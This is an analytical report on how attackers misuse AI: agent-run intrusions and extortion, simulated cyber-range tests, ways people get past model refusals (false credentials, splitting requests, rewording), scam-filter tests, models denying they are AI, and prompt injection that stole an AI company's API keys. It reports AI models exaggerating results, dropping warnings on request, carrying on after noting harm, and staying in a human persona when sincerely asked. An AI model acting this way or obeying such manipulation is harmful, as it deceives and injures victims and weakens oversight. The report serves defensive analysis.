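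Political campaigns already reach voters with billions of text messages in each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. Campaigns may not need to hide their use of AI. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release about the study. Chen and colleagues also found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI. Requiring campaigns to label their chatbots would let voters know they are talking to an AI, but it might not make the chatbots less persuasive.

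Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies that run these chatbots can decide which positions their models will argue for and, unlike operators of fake accounts, they don't have to find an audience. None of the operations in the two companies' reports had that kind of control over a popular chatbot.

Even with a willing audience, an operator would have to counter the fading effect of each conversation. The obvious way is to talk to people repeatedly, which costs much less with a model than with human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would add to the effect, only keep it from fading, or make people tired of the subject.

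## How much skill does a cyber-attack still need?

Skill was usually the main obstacle to a cyber-attack, because intruders had to find a way into a network, work out how its parts connected, and recognise what was worth stealing. AI models now do much of this work. In a UK government test, the best of them broke into a well-protected network without human help. But in most known attacks that used AI, people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. Many of these attackers evidently knew how to hack before they used AI.

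### Two cases from 2025

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, collected login details and chose which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The stolen material included patient records, bank details and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid.

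The criminal set the goals, told Claude that the work was authorised security testing, and gave it a file of preferred methods. Unless the criminal copied that file from someone else, it suggests a fair knowledge of how intrusions work, so AI may have reduced the labour this person needed more than the skill. Anthropic concludes that one operator can now have the impact of a criminal team. It also says, more modestly, that the attacks would have been harder and slower for one person to carry out by hand.

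The same report has better evidence of AI replacing skill in a case of employment fraud. North Korean operatives had obtained remote engineering jobs at technology companies to raise money for the country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they kept jobs for which operatives used to need extensive training.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used a system built around Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis for Anthropic, reports that the victims included government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude scouted the networks, broke in, moved through them and collected data, choosing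 its own next steps. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack.

Some security researchers didn't believe Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked in an interview with Ars Technica why Claude would do what these attackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with refusals and made-up answers. Other critics objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence for outsiders to check, and that hackers had been automating parts of their work for years. Anthropic's own account partly supported the critics. Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. Anthropic also had to correct an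 early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) again describes an agent that made tactical decisions and needed people only "at a few key moments", but it gives the critics nothing new to check.

Newer models have since done more in controlled tests, which makes it harder to doubt that a model could do this at all. Those tests can't show what Claude did in 2025. Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't settle how much skill the attackers needed, because humans still made a few decisions, and an amateur might have got them all wrong.

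### Four kinds of attacker

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding similar automation among every kind of attacker it investigated. Four of its cases involve people who probably started with very different levels of skill, so they give some idea of what AI adds at each level.

The Russian espionage group needed the least help. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents ran much of the phishing, carried out parts of the intrusions and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions. Besides the drone software, the group stole emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's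 office, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. A group like this had skilled hackers long before AI, so AI probably freed up some of their time.

Other attackers seem to have relied on AI to understand the systems they were attacking. Anthropic thinks that they often didn't understand these systems themselves, and suspects that several were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. The attackers often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen login could open, and let it explore, write programs and keep trying.

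They still did a lot of damage. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and reached systems holding tens of millions of an airline's passenger records. They also broke into one software supplier and got data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

The affiliates decided for themselves how to make money from the thefts. They put stolen files on a public website to pressure a victim to pay, and one ran a shop selling card details. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same affiliate had broken into and extorted. Claude's help with the thefts evidently didn't make up for some affiliates' carelessness. The shop's owner, for example, left a server address and several access codes exposed.

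The group in the Chinese city of Changsha had some training. Two members were computing undergraduates. One member had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student records from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

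The Changsha group used a lead agent to divide the work among many others, and saved notes on targets and stolen logins so that the agents could continue in the next session. Some agents kept collecting material and looking for software flaws while their operators were away. The operators were more involved in the intrusions themselves. Anthropic notes that they focused their hands-on work on victims inside China, although their agents scouted foreign governments across several regions. The agents may have found more openings than the operators had time to follow up, or the operators may have had reasons to be more cautious abroad.

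The case of a lone French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, better supports the replacement view. In spring 2026 this person used Claude, through stolen API keys, to attack European political parties, media organisations and think-tanks. AI agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked findings. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen data included details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, applications from students (some of them minors), and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

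The hacktivist also used AI to build a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen data, and published it on the dark web so that visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. But it isn't clear that a beginner could have run this campaign. The hacktivist built specialised software and a system for managing the agents, which suggests some programming knowledge, though Claude may have supplied much of that knowledge too.

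Across these cases, Anthropic found that people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the attacks. It also warned against using automation as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Automation mainly makes attacks cheaper, so more organisations become worth attacking. To use invented numbers, if a break-in cost $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time and brought in $2,000 on average, few criminals would bother. If an agent could do the same work for $200, they would have a reason to attack every organisation of that kind they could find.

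### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

Attackers can do a lot with stolen passwords and with flaws that software makers have already fixed. Finding a flaw the maker doesn't know about has traditionally taken much more specialised knowledge. This is why the zero-day exploit in Google's May 2026 report, which Google believed criminals had developed with AI, attracted so much attention.

The flaw let attackers get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a widely used tool for managing computer systems. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google caught the group before mass exploitation began. Google didn't believe the criminals had used its Gemini models, but didn't identify the model they used.

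It matters whether the model found the flaw or only helped write the program to exploit it. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* credits AI with both. The software trusted something it shouldn't have, a kind of logic error that traditional automated tools can miss. If a model did find the flaw, AI replaced some of the most specialised work in hacking. But an exploit is easier to recover than a record of how its makers found the flaw, and without that record it is hard to rule out that a person spotted it.

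Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of such a discovery on the criminal forums, but Anthropic's cases suggest that Google's wasn't the only one. The Changsha group had agents examine a major security product. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own lab. In another project, the agents identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, though some may have been false alarms. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites.

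Anthropic nevertheless concludes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. An attack can exploit a new flaw and still be of a familiar kind. A small group with some training can now use familiar techniques to do work that used to need specialists.

### What most banned accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues give a broader picture than Anthropic's selected cases. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

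Most of these attackers used AI to prepare their attacks. About 67% used it to write malicious software, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one part of a network to another after breaking in. This is closer to how members of criminal forums use AI, mostly as a coding assistant, than to the autonomous campaigns in Anthropic's case studies.

However, attackers seem to have been using AI for more dangerous work by the end of the year. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six.

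That rise probably exaggerates the change. The score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks worked, so someone with working malicious software but no known victim can score highly. It also gives extra weight to activity inside a victim's network, so a shift towards that activity raises scores automatically. Individual activities changed less. AI-assisted searches for user accounts inside networks rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. If a lot of accounts had been just below the medium line, modest changes like these could have pushed many over it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that Anthropic may have become better at detecting dangerous activity.

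Anthropic reports that the least-skilled attackers used AI for about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20. Beginners can therefore attempt nearly as wide a range of techniques as experts. But the comparison doesn't show how often either group succeeded, and beginners might have tried more techniques because their earlier attempts failed. Experts may also not have asked for help with techniques they already knew, which would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

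Attackers who used open-weight models for the more sensitive stages would be missing from the data or would appear only as people writing software.

### Breaking into simulated networks

Researchers can measure what a model does without human skill by having it attack a simulated network on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The results changed a great deal during 2026.

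In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

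AISI then built harder ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its main systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers.

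GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

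The models also did some original security research, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. They formed theories about how the protected systems worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. An attacker who had ready-made tools but didn't understand them couldn't do this kind of work.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no people or AI systems watched for attacks or responded to them. The researchers had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

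AISI had also set up a router wrongly, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the test easier than AISI intended, though not necessarily unrealistic, because real networks contain mistakes too. But the test can't show how the models would have done without this mistake.

The lack of defenders in the test is probably a more serious limitation. An agent that works for 15 hours has many chances to trigger an alarm, and a security team that noticed one could disconnect the affected machines. But many smaller organisations have nobody watching overnight. AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results, so the test may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same models.

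The change from no successes to success in every run makes progress look more sudden than it probably was. A range counts as solved only when the model reaches the final goal, so a moderate improvement at each step can greatly increase how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps in a row without retries. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish about 3% of its attempts (0.9 to the power of 32). With a 99% success rate at each step, it will finish about 72%.

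Tests with more gradual scoring show a smaller jump between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model must find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. The new models released that spring then exceeded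 that trend.

AISI concluded that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human intervention, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to the second ability, but only on one undefended network.

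### Which skills attackers still need

Models have also broken into real systems, not just simulated ones, without an attacker directing them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that this happened in the summer of 2026, during security tests of models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents provide little evidence of how the models would do against a well-defended organisation.

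No public case shows an attacker doing what the models did in Zero Energy. The exploit_agent system that Google found came closest in autonomy, but it relied on flaws that updates had already fixed. In November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability beyond what typical attackers could already get.

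Three weeks before that, experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both observations could be right, because if attackers who used to work by hand switch to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total doesn't.

Attackers have less access to models than testers do, which explains part of the gap between tests and attacks. AISI tested models with their safeguards off, while attackers have to get round them, and developers have restricted the release of some of their strongest models. Attackers can avoid both obstacles by using open-weight models, but these are less capable. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.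 If that lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

Attackers may also have little reason to use everything a model can do. A criminal who can get into hundreds of organisations with stolen passwords gains nothing from spending 15 hours on a hardened network unless it holds something special. A spy agency might well make that effort, and would also be better at hiding it.

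The need for technical knowledge has fallen furthest in writing attack software, understanding unfamiliar systems and sorting stolen data. AI has repeatedly helped attackers with these tasks, from a lone activist to a state espionage group. Finding new flaws also requires specialists less than it did, but the evidence comes from fewer cases, and some of the people involved had training.

There is much less evidence that AI can replace the skill of hiding from people who are looking for an intruder. The Russian group's agents could get its malicious software past security products, but the group already had experienced hackers, and evading a security team takes different skills from evading software. AISI's test did not include a security team. The carelessness of one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate suggests that an attacker can use AI to steal a great deal without learning to cover their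 tracks.

Attackers also still need to understand people and markets to choose a victim who can pay, judge whether a threat will work and find a buyer for stolen data. Models can give advice on this too. The extortionist of 2025 had Claude suggest ransom amounts and ways to profit from the data. To judge whether the advice was good, we would need to know how many of the victims paid.

For many targets, an attacker never needed much skill. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who attributes the danger to weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". Competent attackers were scarce, so an organisation that left old flaws unfixed could hope that none of them would get round to attacking it. An agent that costs $168 a run makes that scarcity much less of a protection.

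## Why safeguards fail over a conversation

Commercial AI models refuse most plainly harmful requests. In the documented cases, people got help by lying about who they were, splitting a project into separate requests, rewording a request after a refusal, or asking for text that was harmless in itself. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models. Attackers mostly made requests that would have been reasonable for a model to fulfil for someone else.

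### Lying about who is asking

Google describes an attacker, apparently linked to China, who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, a game in which people practise hacking, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The attacker seems to have learned from this, and told the same story in many later requests.

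Google points out that these requests would have been innocent if a real competitor had made them. The right response depended on who was asking, and Gemini's only evidence of that was the attacker's own claim.

Members of an Iranian state-sponsored group also met refusals, and claimed to be students finishing a university project or writing a paper. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In May 2026 Google was still seeing attackers invent professional roles, including one group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in router software.

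A lie of this kind is easy to tell, but continuing to talk to the model can expose the attacker. The Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

Checking people's identities would expose some of these lies, but it would help less with users whose claims are roughly true. A Chinese contractor told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, then had it produce briefings that presented dissidents as threats to stability. Anthropic thinks the contractor probably had government clients, so the stated role was close to the real one.

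### Asking for the parts

An Iranian attacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006, used free Claude accounts to build malicious software and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran, including some pages that posed as tools for getting round censorship. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker divided the project into web-development tasks that each looked harmless and spread them across later, smaller sessions.

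The resulting tools included a program that recorded what people typed while using the messaging app Telegram. Anthropic saw the attacker build and test the tools with Claude, but did not see the attacker use Claude to run live attacks.

Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the divided work, so it is unclear how much the attacker gained by dividing it. A 90% refusal rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, somebody who tried seven times would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused a request will probably refuse a close copy of it, but an attacker can fail many times and still cause harm by succeeding once.

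Dividing a malicious project into requests that a model will accept takes some skill. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who wanted software for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT refused their direct requests, so they asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of their requests required a deep knowledge of Windows, and they had to know which pieces they needed and how to fit them together.

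Refusals may therefore preserve some of the skill barrier that AI otherwise lowers. A beginner who can only ask for the finished program gets nothing, but an expert only loses some time. This would help explain why beginners on the criminal forums complained that they got little from AI tools. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these criminals any ability they couldn't have got from public sources.

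A request for software can also reveal less about the user's purpose than a request for a written report. For example, a user can ask for help fixing a browser extension without revealing what it is for, which is harder to do when asking for a file on a named dissident. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian surveillance units to profile people and write propaganda, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many of the units' requests for surveillance software.

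### Trying again in other words

Users can also learn from a refusal what to change. The operators of the Malaysian election platform asked Claude to work on a dossier, which Claude identified as material for political defamation. Claude also objected to wording that suggested a psychological operation. According to Anthropic, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

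The Russian-speaking operator at the Central African radio station had Claude help score employees' articles, partly on political grounds. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label but did not change the scoring.

Another of Claude's objections at the station may have achieved more. The operator wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a story based on anonymous sources. This might have protected them, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the new story still identified the people.

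In a case from China, Claude initially refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request in further prompts, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic links this activity to a police academy student. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

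Sometimes the user overruled the model. One person working for Russian state media had Claude write up claims, which Claude marked as unverified, then told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

Models can't treat every reworded request as suspicious, because honest people also reword requests after a refusal. A nurse who is refused an answer about a lethal dose, for example, may need to explain that she is checking a prescription. A user who keeps returning to the same project after several refusals is a better warning sign, but a safeguard can detect this only if it tracks earlier requests.

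### When the text is innocent

In most of these cases, someone who read all of a user's requests together could probably have seen that they added up to a password stealer, a smear or a list of people to intimidate. But Claude's messages for the dating apps could have looked harmless even when read together. Anthropic says that the deception and the way the studio made money were "not visible from inside any exchange".

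Suppose Claude asks a lonely man how his day went. On an honest companion app, he knows he is talking to a model and may enjoy the conversation. But the studio told its customers that everyone on its apps was human, and charged them to keep talking. On those apps, the same question was part of a fraud. It was harmful because the customer falsely believed a person was writing, and the studio encouraged that belief to keep him paying.

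This problem differs from the other three. Better training could help a model notice that a set of coding tasks adds up to a password stealer, or that a new label hides the old request, but the model can't tell from messages alone what an advertisement on another website promised. A false claim to be a security tester also depends on facts outside the conversation, but a request to exploit a computer at least gives the model a reason to consider them, unlike a friendly question about someone's day.

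The dating apps' order to hide that it was automated gave Claude a weak warning, because the developer of an honest role-play app may also want its characters to stay in role. But in a few exchanges, Claude noted the harm and still carried on.

OpenAI found that some scammers paste a target's messages into a chatbot. This gives the model a little more information, enough to identify the persona as invented, but a novelist drafting a conversation between two characters might make much the same request.

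### What the filters caught

Gressel and colleagues tested whether filters that developers can add to their products would detect a romance-baiting scam. The filters were Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Because they could not ethically send victims' real conversations to outside companies, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 scam dialogues based on a scammers' playbook. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism.

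Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day. The filters checked each message separately, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it. A filter therefore had at least 210 chances to catch each scam.

| Type of dialogue (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
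| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversation | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The table shows how many dialogues each filter flagged. Gressel and colleagues checked those dialogues and put the detection rate for romance-baiting at 0.0%, because every flag was a false alarm. For example, OpenAI's filter had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

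The figure of zero counts only flags raised for the right reason. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues for the wrong reasons and only one ordinary conversation, so a reviewer who checked those flags would have found many scams. But the filter may have flagged the dialogues only because they were long or intimate, in which case it would also flag many conversations between real couples.

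Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands, but none of the romance-baiting scams. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly screen for abusive language and missed every kind of scam, so we can learn little from their results about romance-baiting in particular.

The dialogues also stopped before anyone asked for money, so a filter could have detected the scam only by flagging a growing friendship. The test therefore shows the limits of checking individual messages, but not of other measures a provider can take. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both caught romance scams by investigating accounts.

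### Models that deny being AI

A victim can ask whether they are talking to an AI. If the model always answered truthfully, the victim could learn the most important fact they are missing, and the provider would not need to know anything about the scammer.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would admit to being AI while using the persona from their texting experiment. They put five questions to each model 20 times, in separate sessions. Some were simple questions about whether it was a bot, and in one the person also said they felt uncomfortable talking to an AI that was pretending to be human. The models kept up the human persona in all 300 attempts. The researchers had found that a single sentence in the instructions was enough to override the models' training to disclose what they were.

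Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. There is some reason to doubt this, because Claude hardly ever broke character on the dating apps in April 2026. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many customers sincerely asked whether they were talking to an AI.

A disclosure rule would also affect people who use role-play apps and want a character to insist that it is human. They already know the truth, so an occasional interruption would harm them much less than a month of deception harms a victim. But the rule wouldn't help when a worker copies the model's replies by hand, because the worker can leave out the disclosure.

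Gressel and colleagues also suggest testing a suspicious conversation partner with tasks that humans do better than models, such as certain kinds of counting. These tests may soon stop working, since models keep improving at such tasks.

### Refusals that held

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found related videos with no more than four views each.

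The refusal held, but its effect on the campaign is hard to judge. The campaign reached almost nobody, but the same is true of many campaigns that do use ChatGPT. The user also mentioned locally run Chinese models, so the operation had alternatives. The user's return helped OpenAI, because the status report gave its investigators hashtags to search for.

Claude also gave only partial help to a Chinese operation that was recruiting informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters. Anthropic reports that Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies for an operator who didn't know the language. The refusals covered some of the worst requests but did not stop the basic operation.

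There is better evidence that strong safeguards can make people give up on a particular model. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable by collecting its answers. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

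### The cost of refusing

Providers could stop more misuse by refusing more requests, but they would also turn away more honest users. A security researcher testing a flaw may write the same request as a criminal hacker. A novelist or playwright may want a believable con artist or a lover who lies.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. If that is right, a blanket rule against discussing scams could block up to three people seeking protection for each scammer it stopped.

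When misuse is rare, even a small error rate can also mean that most flagged conversations are ordinary ones. In the filter test, Llama Guard wrongly flagged one of the 250 ordinary conversations, or 0.4%. If one conversation in 10,000 were part of a scam (an invented figure), a million conversations would include 100 scams. A filter with this error rate would wrongly flag about 4,000 ordinary conversations, or about 40 for every scam, even if it caught every scam. A provider could have staff review the flagged conversations, but it could hardly block them all automatically.

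Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about biology, where the same knowledge can produce a medicine or a weapon. It argues that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when it can't tell what the user intends. It wants to offer the most advanced biological help only to users it has reason to trust. Security researchers could also prove their credentials, but novelists have no obvious credential to show, and few people would accept needing approval to write fiction.

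### Judging the whole account

OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, because a meaningful share of the threats it finds involve ordinary tasks such as translating text or building a website. It doesn't say how many abusive accounts this approach catches, or how many honest users it wrongly affects.

Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that providers can often find influence operations without waiting for a complaint. Anthropic found seven of the nine operations through its own detection systems or investigations. It learned of the other two from tips, one from researchers who study the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. These numbers don't give a detection rate, because they leave out any operations that nobody caught.

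Some operators made their purpose obvious to anyone who looked at more than one article. The Bangladeshi operator who wrote false stories for rural voters had named the program that requested them "fake_news_3.py".

Evidence from beyond the conversations might also have exposed the dating apps sooner, because Claude had helped to build them. The studio's technical documents described a feature that ran only while app stores were reviewing the product. That feature, together with thousands of personas instructed to deny being automated, would have looked much more suspicious than the conversations did.

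However, one person can use many accounts. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and GTG-30006 spread its work across 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Google has also seen hackers use services that pool accounts from several AI companies, and automated tools that register new ones. Many people can also share the same access through a reseller. One reseller that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so judging all its traffic together could mean blaming some of them for what others did. Google suggests that providers look for signs of these services in network data, which would help them decide which activity belongs together.

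Providers also need to keep records of conversations in order to judge accounts. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores none of their conversations. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking. Stricter record-keeping would make this harder, but providers would then also store the private conversations of people on honest companion apps.

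Gressel and colleagues recommend monitoring how a conversation develops for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. That might catch a romance-baiting scam before the victim pays. It would have been less useful against the dating apps, where customers paid by topping up an allowance. It could also fail if a scammer moved the discussion of money to another service. The AI provider may then need help from a company that can see the rest of the scam, as OpenAI got from WhatsApp in the Poipet case.

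## Attacks on AI systems that other people use

Judging an account by its whole history only helps if the account's owner is the one doing harm. Attackers can also exploit a model that someone else is using, by planting instructions in material the model reads or by stealing an access key, and the owner may have done nothing suspicious.

These attacks don't fit easily into the dispute about uplift. An attacker who gets no help from AI still benefits when other people use it, because those people have given their models access to email, passwords and money.

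### Why a model can mistake a web page for an order

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Older software can keep the two apart. When a customer types a name into a well-designed online form, for example, the program sends the name to its database separately from the command to store it, so the database never runs the name as a command.

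Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has hidden an instruction on it, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to recommend a blue hat. A program fetches the page and adds its text to the user's request, usually with labels marking where the page begins and ends. All of this text can influence the model's answer, including the hidden instruction. If the model's training works, it treats the instruction as part of the page and summarises the advice on tomatoes, but if the training fails, the summary ends by recommending a hat. The labels help, but they are text too, and the model has learned to respect them only most of the time.

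Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction in what they read, because users often want them to follow some. A user might ask an assistant to order the ingredients in a recipe, or to deal with the requests in a manager's email. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to write one that seems to belong to the task.

An assistant that obeys hidden text does little harm if it only recommends a hat, but the harm can be serious if it can act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. If the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox and the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. For an agent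 that browses the web, the hidden text could be in a product description, a comment or an advert. Security Boulevard (2026) points out that the attacker then only needs to alter a web page, and doesn't have to break into the victim's company or the AI provider.

### From hotel bookings to AI companies

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used prompt injection to steal from an AI company. The criminal had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. In one of those break-ins, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

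The AI company ran an automated testing system that held live API keys for several AI providers. The criminal planted instructions that made the system hand over its credentials, including those keys. The criminal then used the keys, at the company's expense, to continue attacking the company and some unrelated targets.

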